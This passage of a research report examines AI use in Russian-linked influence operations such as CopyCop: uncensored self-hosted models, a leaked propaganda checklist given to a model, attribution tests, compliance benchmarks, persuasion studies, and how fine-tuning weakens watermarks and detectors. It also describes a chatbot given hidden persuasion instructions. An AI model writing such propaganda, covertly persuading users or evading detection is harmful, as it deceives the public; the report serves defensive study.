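Recorded Future also tried to identify the exact model. One of the stray messages, from February 2025, gave the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) as January 2023. The company thought the closest match was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose cutoff it gave as March 2023. It named the two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi, as the likely candidates.

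These details are inconsistent. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, describe both Dolphin and Lexi as versions of Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Meta gives a cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1, and Recorded Future links to Meta's document for Llama 3. Recorded Future probably wrote the wrong version number, since it writes "Llama 3" elsewhere in the same report.

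Even with this corrected, the cutoff is weak evidence. The dates are two months apart, and Recorded Future acknowledges that models can be inexact about their own cutoffs. Models often repeat dates they have seen in training text. The popularity of Dolphin and Lexi is a reasonable guide to what a hobbyist would download, but not evidence of what Dougan downloaded. If he did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, CopyCop may be using a private version that investigators can't obtain.

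### Whether a weaker model caused the mistakes

Recorded Future thinks that local, uncensored models make CopyCop more likely to publish embarrassing errors, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. In its main example, the model was evidently supposed to return an article in JSON, a structured format that lets software put the headline and text in the right places. The model instead replied with a question about what to include, and the network published it.

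This is plausible, especially as the candidate models have only 8 billion parameters, compared with the 13 to 30 billion that Olejnik considers useful for influence work. If Recorded Future is right, operators who leave hosted services gain privacy, but one drawback is that they make visible mistakes.

However, the network also published stray instructions in 2024, when it was probably using OpenAI's models, so the errors in both periods may have appeared because nobody checks the articles. The confused message also included a complaint that the input text was unclear, which could mean that the software copying the original article had failed. Settling the question would require comparing error rates before and after the switch using the same method, and Recorded Future gives no such rates.

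One difference from the fox8 network is that most of its stray messages were refusals, while the 2025 messages that Recorded Future quotes are requests for clarification and notes about the rewriting. One would expect an uncensored model to leave messages like these, but the hosted models of 2024 also followed the operators' political instructions.

### The editorial checklist

Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the operation's websites, published between December 2024 and December 2025. Hosts and registrars were taking the sites down at the time, so the collection, called PROPAGIA, contains only what was still online and is not a representative sample. The comparison set, called SIPA, contains 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 French news sources belonging to the Ouest-France group.

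Researchers used Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, to check every article in PROPAGIA for signs that a language model had written it. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments by the model that wrote them about its own work, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron. Another 81, most of them on one site, contained a role the model had apparently been told to play, typically an expert with over 30 years of experience. The other 42 contained stray English.

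The researchers did not check these counts against human judgments, and the last group probably includes false alarms. One of their examples, an invitation to subscribe and get "the latest posts sent to your email", is standard wording for a subscription box on WordPress, the software behind many CopyCop sites. The 115 comments are much harder to explain without a language model.

The most revealing one is a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model reported on how well it had followed its instructions:

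1. Extract the article from the source page.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep the main point and the people.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Emphasize France's economic problems, if the original mentions them.
9. Speak well of Vladimir Putin.
10. Don't write about people who aren't in the original.

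The model's output marked the eighth point as not applicable, with a note that some economic criticism had been subtly worked in anyway. The fifth point named a second target beside Macron as "Mercredi", French for Wednesday and presumably a garbled name. The article was about Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell but ended up praising Putin's clear-sightedness.

Icard and colleagues say that the operators applied these instructions systematically. The full list appears in only one article, so that conclusion depends on the shorter comments elsewhere and on whether the rest of the collection seems to follow the same instructions. The researchers compared the two collections on several measures that correspond to instructions in the list.

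| Instruction | Measure | French press | PROPAGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and rewrite an article | Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |
| Don't mention other media | Average share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Subjectivity score, based on opinion words | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Objectivity score, based on names, dates and figures | 0.74 | 0.55 |

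PROPAGIA articles were also more negative, and in the researchers' best test they grew more negative toward the end. Icard and colleagues didn't test whether the articles praised Putin or added people who weren't in the original.

The measurements match the rules fairly loosely. An article can quote a minister without mentioning another news outlet. An instruction to reword an article should reduce copying, and some of the repeated sentences might come from the network mirroring its own sites, although the researchers removed exact duplicates.

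A larger problem is that the two collections differ in several ways. One is machine-written propaganda for impostor websites, and the other is ordinary journalism by people. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Propaganda may quote few people even when humans write it. They cite an earlier study of propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023, which found adequate sources in only 35% of the articles, compared with 80% in the mainstream press. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would need two more collections, one of propaganda written by people and one of ordinary news rewritten by a model without political instructions.

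### A rewriting test

Icard and colleagues then tried to determine which model had written the articles, using a method called RAIDAR that Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2024. It relies on the observation that when a language model is asked to improve a text, it tends to change machine-written text less than human writing, presumably because machine-written text already resembles what it would have written itself. The method measures how similar the original and the rewrite are:

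similarity = 1 − lev(t₁, t₂) / max(|t₁|, |t₂|)

Here lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and the vertical bars stand for length in characters. Suppose a model changes "The plan failed" to "The plan has failed". This adds four characters, including a space, and the longer text has 19, so the similarity is 1 − 4/19, or about 0.79. An unchanged text scores 1.

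The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, following seven instructions such as "Polish this text in French," which produced almost 250,000 rewrites. Recorded Future suspected that three of the models had been used for PROPAGIA, and the other four were for comparison. If a Llama 3 model had written PROPAGIA, Llama 3 models should change it less than they change the French press.

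| Model | Family | Did it change PROPAGIA less than the press? | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama | Yes | 138.0 |
| Dolphin | Llama | Yes | 148.7 |
| Lexi | Llama | Yes | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | Yes, by the widest margin | 115.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral | Yes | 71.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen | No clear difference | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No, it changed PROPAGIA more | 83.0 |

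All three suspected models behaved as predicted and two of the comparison models didn't, which gives some support to Recorded Future's attribution. But the clearest result came from Mistral, which nobody had suspected. Icard and colleagues suggest that the operators may have used Mistral models too, or that the Llama and Mistral families produce similar text. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't separate Dolphin from Lexi, since both passed, so at best it points to a group of related models.

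The test can also rank only the models that researchers include, and they included no hosted models. It therefore provides no evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model, and it can't rule out that ChatGPT wrote some of the articles. Averaged over the seven models, the difference between the collections accounted for only about 2% of the variation between articles, so a score for a single article would mean almost nothing.

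This test also mixes machine writing with propaganda. Press articles contain almost three times as many quotations, and a model asked to polish a text might treat quotations differently from other sentences. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the articles contain rather than who wrote them.

The seven models took an average of 95.5 GPU hours each, or about 668 in total, on expensive data-center processors. A university could afford that, but the cost would discourage a newsroom, and it would rise in proportion to the number of candidate models. Icard and colleagues think that identifying the exact model would require signals that take less computing, such as the style of its stray comments.

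### Other campaigns that may have used open models

CopyCop is unusual because so many sources provide evidence about it. The Chinese law enforcement user whom OpenAI described in 2026 also claimed that colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, are another possible example. Researchers at Vanderbilt University publicized them in August 2025. The papers describe a system that monitors public debate, profiles individuals and writes messages to suit them, reportedly using DeepSeek. But a company's description of its own product is weaker evidence of a campaign than hundreds of working websites. GoLaxy also may not have hosted the model itself, because DeepSeek offers its models through its own online service as well as for download. The difference may not matter much to Western investigators, since a Chinese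 provider is unlikely to send them its logs.

Vlahčević Lisinski writes that OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found Russian-linked actors using DeepSeek for influence campaigns. But OpenAI said it couldn't tell which models had made the videos for Stop News, the Russian campaign it described that month. Without more detail, Vlahčević Lisinski's claim is not good evidence that another Russian campaign hosted its own model.

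### Working without a provider's logs

Investigators had no logs from CopyCop's self-hosted phase, so they had to find out in other ways what a provider might have learned.

| What a provider might learn | How investigators learned it about CopyCop | When they published it |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs and pays for the campaign | Documents from a European intelligence service | October 2024 |
| Which model it uses | Dougan's statements, the script on television and the rewriting test, with an uncertain result | September 2025 and August 2026 |
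| The instructions to the model | The checklist and other comments left in articles | August 2026 |
| Which sites belong together | Registration records, shared servers, email addresses and reused images | 2024 and 2025 |
| Unpublished drafts and future plans | Some discussions of plans in the documents, but no drafts | October 2024 |

Investigators recovered a surprising amount, including the instructions given to the model, which are the most private part of using one. But they were lucky to have an intelligence leak, a talkative operator and a network that didn't proofread, and a more disciplined campaign might offer none of these. Only the website evidence came from the ordinary methods of outside investigators, which worked equally well before and after the network got its own server.

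Investigators have continued to get better at identifying who is responsible for a campaign, even without an AI company's help. In December 2025 the German government tied Storm-1516's campaign around the February election to the GRU, according to WTOP's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025). Leaked messages from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, suggest that the operation also coordinates with an official in Putin's administration, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

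The server started running in summer 2024, and the checklist became public two years later, after all 84 of the French sites had shut down. The delay would probably have been shorter with logs.

CopyCop ran its own model, so no company could cut off its access, and governments and researchers had to act against the people and websites involved. The US sanctions of December 2024 did not stop the network from setting up 300 sites the following year. European sanctions on Dougan came a year after the US sanctions, and Storm-1516 was still cloning news outlets in August 2026.

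## Experiments on what models will write and whether it persuades

At the Moscow roundtable, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, but he may not have needed one. An uncensored model helps a propagandist only if ordinary models refuse the work. Researchers can test whether they do by sending them the kind of requests a propagandist would make and counting the refusals.

### Willingness to write for a state campaign

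*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests models on claims that state media were spreading. The researchers work at pattrn.ai, which collects about a million items a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Its software extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. One language model scores how harmful each claim would be, and another checks it against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark uses only high-harm claims that the second model did not find to be true, and it takes 50 new ones every week, so developers can't train a model to pass a fixed list.

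The researchers put each claim to 17 models in four ways. The simplest was a plain request for a social media post, while others cast the model as a news influencer or a campaigner. None of the prompts mentioned propaganda or the claim's source, and the models could not search the web, so they had to detect any problem on their own. The plain request worked best, so operators apparently don't need an elaborate cover story.

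A judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, then sorted the responses. It marked a claim as "amplified" if the response added harmful details, "preserved" if it restated the claim, and "attenuated" if it removed most or all of the harm. A model counted as complying if it amplified or preserved the claim. The judge agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time and on the exact category 84.6% of the time.

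Two control experiments used the same requests with different claims. One used 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The other used 50 well-documented statements that the Chinese government dislikes, such as that it violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the share of responses that complied.

| Model | Weights | State-media claims | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
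|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9.0% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 10.0% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 13.2% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Closed | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% | 77–82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 61.7% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini (two Flash versions) | Closed | 63.8–65.7% | 98–100% | 90–95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 66.5% | 91% | 86% |
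| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 66.6% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral (three sizes) | Open | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% | 94–98% |

Open models complied 71% of the time on average, compared with 39% for closed ones, and the seven most compliant models are all open. But the two groups overlap a good deal. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied about half as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and Google's closed Gemini models complied about as often as DeepSeek's open ones. The developer seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights. Model size hardly matters, and the smallest Ministral model, with 3 billion parameters, behaved much like the one with 14 billion.

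The compliance rate also doesn't measure how the models changed the claims. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but it softened 35% of the claims and never made one worse. The Ministral models added harmful details in 62% to 67% of their responses. In one example, Ministral 8B embellished a claim with a line about turning pathogens into weapons. A propagandist may not want this, since an invented detail may contradict the rest of the campaign or be easy to disprove.

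The controls show that some refusals have little to do with propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of the harmless claims, because it tended to add advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as attenuation. Kimi K3 was as unlikely to repeat a true statement that embarrasses Beijing as it was to repeat a harmful claim from state media. Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship accounts for part of the results for Kimi and DeepSeek. A filter that reacts to any mention of a sensitive subject would stop some propaganda by accident.

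Users can alter a downloadable model so that it no longer refuses requests. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited research center NATO StratCom COE, treats copies stripped of their safety controls as an acute risk.

Most of these models would be useful to a propagandist even unaltered. In the earlier cost example, a model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. If refusal were the only reason to discard a draft, the three Claude models would fall below that threshold, Kimi K3 would be right at it, and the other 13 would easily exceed it. Refusals also take less time to review than bad drafts, because a reviewer can spot them at a glance. A refusal may not stop a campaign either, as in the operation against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI reported.

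InfoOps Bench covers only English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. The benchmark's results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 complied about four times as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which complied about 3% of the time. A campaign that depends on a hosted model is subject to such changes, whether they make the model more or less compliant.

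### An earlier test on elections

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 older models in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024). They wrote 2,200 requests for false stories about British elections. Half were about voting, such as a wrong polling date, and half were about members of Parliament, such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds. The requests covered four steps of a campaign: a news article, a profile for a fake account, a post reacting to the article and a reply agreeing with the post.

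Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than 10% of either set of requests. Two of these have open weights, so here too openness was a poor predictor of whether a model would comply. These three were more likely to refuse requests to write in a right-wing voice or to target a woman or a Labour politician. Models that refused the malicious requests generally also refused some of 50 ordinary questions about elections. Llama 3, which came out nine months after Llama 2, refused far fewer of both the malicious requests and the ordinary questions.

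Williams and colleagues don't think models should necessarily refuse these requests, and suggest that providers look for patterns of misuse across many requests. Most people who ask for a tweet complaining about a politician will do no harm with it, and a model can't identify the exceptions from a single request. Looking for patterns can work only for hosted models, so hosted and open models differ less in what they will write than in whether anyone can monitor their use.

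Models refuse even less often when asked for ordinary political arguments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to persuade Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. In the first of their two experiments, no model refused. An influence operation that sticks to debatable opinions, as many do, would have little reason to look for an uncensored model.

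### Whether readers can tell

Williams and colleagues also recruited 2,340 people in the UK for three experiments on whether they could recognize the AI-written material. At each of the four steps, a participant saw 15 items from one model mixed with 15 written by another team of researchers, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one.

For nine of the 13 models, participants labeled more than half of the machine-written items as human. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Both scored higher than the human writing shown beside them. GPT-2 and T5, both from 2019, scored lowest. Models did worst on a story about a changed date for local elections in London, where invented local detail may have been easier to spot.

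The small open models Phi-2, Mistral and Gemma, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, passed as human about as often as GPT-4, a large hosted model, although Gemma did somewhat worse because participants easily recognized its refusals. Models smaller than those Olejnik considers useful for influence work therefore seem to be enough for short posts. Williams and colleagues ran several of the open models with Ollama, the program that later appeared in Dougan's television footage, and compressed them to four bits per parameter as a hobbyist would.

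They also compared the cost of producing ten articles a day for a month. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500, Google's hosted Gemini $0.30, and Llama 3 on a rented machine $9. Self-hosting costs 30 times as much as using the hosted model, but the difference is less than the service would charge for one article. These figures leave out the time spent reading drafts, which accounts for nearly all the cost in Musser's calculation.

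The experiment is somewhat artificial. Participants knew that some items came from a machine, which would make most people more suspicious than they are on social media. They also saw 15 items by the same model together, so they could learn its patterns. Both probably made detection easier than it would be in a feed. An academic's imitation of a troll may also be less convincing than a real troll's posts.

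### Persuasion in surveys

Text that passes as human helps a campaign only if it also persuades. The experiment behind Musser's example of 18 propaganda articles was an early attempt to measure this. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. In December 2021, they showed some of the articles to 8,221 US adults and asked whether they agreed with the main claim, for example that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

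| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt, best of three | 52.7% |

GPT-3 without help was therefore almost as persuasive as the propagandists, and a little help made it equally persuasive. The last row somewhat overstates its persuasiveness, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best articles using the same answers that they then reported, which a propagandist would not have in advance.

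GPT-3 is now outdated, and the more important question for open models is what makes one model more persuasive than another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people about 50% more.

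The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Gain in points | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | Developers of large models |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 | OpenAI |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | Any user |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | Any user |
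| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.26, within chance | Users with the weights |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 | Users with a model that predicts persuasion |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, closed models | 0.63 | Users with a model that predicts persuasion |

The result most relevant to open models is for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among its replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says this shows that small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

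"Fine-tuned" is a slightly misleading description, because it usually means retraining the model, and retraining Llama on persuasive conversations gained almost nothing. The gain came from a second model, which picked from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. So the small open model relied on a large hosted one throughout. An operator who wanted to avoid a provider would need an open model that could make the same predictions, and the data to train it. A state could probably get both, but the experiment doesn't show that this approach works.

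Most of the other gains don't require the weights either. Any user can tell a hosted model to argue with facts, and the largest single gain came from training that only OpenAI could do. On this evidence, the companies with closed models had at least as much control over persuasiveness as people who download open ones.

### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive models were mostly less truthful. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The combination's claims were inaccurate 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the average condition.

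However, people seem to be persuaded by the number of checkable claims, not by falsehood. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When the researchers told the largest Llama 3.1 model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly seems to run out of true ones. This may be a minor drawback for a propagandist, since few readers check, but a fact-checker can publicize every false claim.

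Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on whether telling models to use facts generally makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, they gave newer closed models the same instruction, which made hardly any difference for Claude, Gemini and Grok and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. Their main finding was that chatbots are now more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The conversations were longer than the videos, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the advantage may come from holding someone's attention for longer. Claude was the most persuasive family in both experiments, although the newer Claude models were the most reluctant to write propaganda in InfoOps Bench.

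### DC Weekly before and after it adopted a model

Survey experiments can't show whether a working campaign would benefit from AI, but DC Weekly, Dougan's fake Washington news site, offers a rare comparison. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

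Until September 20, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and swapped in its own name. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published the same day, now largely by Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day stated that it had been generated with "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". OpenAI had newer models by then, and models often misidentify themselves, so the exact version is uncertain, but the evidence points to a hosted model.

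The site's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier rate after the switch. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so easier writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stray text in the articles shows that the operators also had a model score incoming stories for importance. One Fox News report on the US tax agency scored 75. Automating the choice of stories may have saved more time than automating the rewriting.

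The range of topics also widened. The researchers used a statistical method that divides each article among 28 topics, and measured the mix with its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article on two topics, that is roughly the difference between a 92–8 split and an 83–17 split.

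This is a slightly odd measure of a site's breadth, because it describes the mixture of subjects within each article. A newspaper with 28 sections, each on one subject, would score 0. The change in sources is more convincing. Copying had limited the operators to outlets that already shared their slant, but now they could take a story from a mainstream or foreign-language outlet and have the model add the slant. Coverage of crime and guns also increased, even after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine, though they can't say whether the operators intended this.

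Wack and colleagues then tested whether the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 US adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

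The study supports the idea that a model lets a campaign publish more without becoming less convincing. It doesn't show that more people read the articles, because it counted articles, not visitors, and the site's greatest success, the yacht story, was a fabrication rather than rewritten news. It also doesn't show what an open model adds, since OpenAI's model seems to have been enough. A similar comparison around summer 2024, when the network moved to its own server, would come closer to answering that, but it would be harder to do because by then the operators were running dozens of sites and trying to avoid exposure.

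### From a survey to a feed

Most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed reached few people, so differences in text quality seem to matter little. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, the original propaganda raised agreement by 23 points and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1, which means the original had about 20% more effect per reader. In the Fish Food campaign, the choice of account apparently made a much larger difference, so an operator who could improve either the writing or the accounts should start with the accounts.

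Participants in these experiments were paid to read an article or take part in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for a second. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this difference in attention as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, factual exchanges that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to choose to sit through. Covert posts are closer to the study's 200-word messages than to its conversations, and are even shorter. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also suggests that one-off messages may work less well than exchanges over several turns.

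Researchers also choose survey participants at random, while a campaign reaches whoever follows its accounts. Followers of a partisan account tend to agree with it already, so it has less room to change their opinions. In Hackenburg's study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start, and those are the people a partisan account is least likely to reach.

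Effects also fade, though not always completely. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) better shows what happens when people don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. In its pilot, which involved 4,423 people, some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to defend social media whenever the subject came up. Others used a chatbot that gave a balanced account. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were active, by 0.10 at the next measurement, and by 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, nine weeks after the instructions ended. The main study found little effect on political views. The method is closer to covert influence than a survey is, but people had chosen to use the chatbot, an advantage that a stranger's post doesn't have.

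In other ways, surveys may underestimate how persuasive covert posts are, because people who know they are talking to a machine can discount what it says. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions that 2,144 Americans held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party cut its effect by 28%. An impostor posing as a neighbor or a fellow party member avoids that kind of suspicion until someone exposes the account. Most of ChatGPT's effect survived the warning, though, so exposure may not undo the persuasion.

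Single-article experiments also leave out repetition. People are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited it by pasting one message into many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens if a model rewords the message each time, so that a reader sees the same claim from several apparently independent people. This might persuade readers in a way that a better-written single post would not. But a campaign needs enough accounts with overlapping readers before anyone sees the claim twice, and most of the exposed networks struggled to reach any readers.

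## Tests of detectors on text from tuned models

If a campaign has a model reword one message for hundreds of accounts, investigators have no identical posts to search for, but the rewording may leave statistical traces. Investigators use machine-text detectors to look for these traces. People who expect open models to help propagandists more than investigators predict that the traces will disappear once an operator fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps the result private.

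### How detectors work

One kind of detector is a classifier, a small language model trained on thousands of texts labeled as human or machine-written. Developers often start from RoBERTa, a 2019 model built for analyzing text. Icard and colleagues, who reviewed detection methods before choosing one for CopyCop, write that classifiers are accurate on text like their training examples but do worse on text from other models, on other subjects or in other languages.

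Other detectors need no labeled examples, only the probability that a language model assigns to each word of a text. They usually measure each word's surprise, −ln(p), where p is that probability. A word with a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a 10% probability has a surprise of 2.30. Models mostly write words to which they assign a high probability, so a low average surprise over the whole text suggests that a machine wrote it.

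A post about an odd subject can have high average surprise even if a model wrote it, because the detector doesn't have the request that led to the post. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two methods from 2024, correct for this by comparing the words in the text with the words a model would probably have chosen in the same places. Fast-DetectGPT's score is the log-probability of the text minus the average for those alternatives, divided by their standard deviation, and a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

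Binoculars uses two models. It divides the text's average surprise under the first model by the average surprise one would expect if the second model had picked the words:

B = [−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(xᵢ)] / [−(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w qᵢ(w) ln pᵢ(w)]

Here n is the number of words, xᵢ is the word at position i, and pᵢ(w) and qᵢ(w) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to word w at that position. Suppose a text begins "The voters were", and the first model gives "angry" 50%, "tired" 40% and "purple" 10%, while the second gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected surprise is 0.92. If the next word is "angry", its surprise is 0.69, so the ratio at that position is 0.69/0.92, or 0.75. If it is "purple", the ratio is 2.5. A low ratio over a whole text suggests that a machine wrote it.

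Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both need a model's full probabilities, so investigators usually run them on open-weight models. Fast-DetectGPT works best with the model that wrote the text, while Binoculars uses two substitute models. RAIDAR, the rewriting test that Icard and colleagues used, needs no probabilities.

### Watermarks and downloaded models

A watermark is a signal that a model's operator adds to text as the model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the version the company began using in August. When several next words would work about equally well, a program normally uses a random number to choose one. A watermarking program instead derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can calculate how well the word choices match it.

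Detecting a watermark takes a fair amount of text. In a simpler scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the key marks part of the vocabulary as favored at each position, and the program picks favored words more often than chance would. Suppose half the words are favored and the watermarked model picks one 70% of the time. A 30-word post from the model would contain about 21 favored words, and a human writer would use at least that many by luck about 2% of the time. A 400-word article would contain about 280, which a human writer would practically never reach by luck.

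A company that hosts a model runs the program that chooses the words, so it can apply the watermarking key to everything its customers generate. Users of an open-weight model run that program themselves and can choose not to apply a key. Icard and colleagues therefore consider watermarking unsuitable when the person generating the text doesn't want to cooperate.

Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights instead, so that the model produces certain words more often whatever program runs it. According to *OpenMarkX* (2025), these watermarks survive compression well but fade when someone trains the model further. In a test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the most durable one caught 43% of machine texts after 300 steps of further training on math problems and 17% after 1,500 steps, with false alarms on 1% of human texts. Its best competitors caught 22% and 8% at the same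 two points.

Further training also seems to weaken watermarks most in the kind of writing the model is trained for. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) trained watermarked models on math, and none of the watermarks it tested lasted in the models' answers to math questions. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes a newer watermark for open models, also describes the risk that a watermark can stay strong in a tuned model's general writing but weaken in the tasks the model was tuned on. A propagandist who tunes a model on tweets wants it to write tweets, so a watermark that survives only in other kinds of text would be of little use to investigators.

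### When the tuned model stays private

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of Canada's National Research Council tested detectors against the kind of model a moderately capable operator might build. Canada's defense department funded the study. The researchers started with 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 contentious topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They then generated 505,159 posts on the same topics with two closed models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two open ones (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion).

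They also fine-tuned each model on either 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 so that it would write more like an ordinary Twitter user. Tuning cost at most 30 cents for the larger Llama model and up to $26 for GPT-4o. In the earlier cost example, an operator would need 36,000 posts to recover the $600 that Musser had assumed for tuning, but only 18 posts to recover 30 cents.

The first test deliberately favored the defenders. Dawkins and colleagues trained RoBERTa on up to 6,000 posts from the model it had to detect, along with as many human tweets. Half of the posts in each test were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for the original models and for those tuned on 2,000 tweets, next to GPTZero, a commercial detector that had no information about the models.

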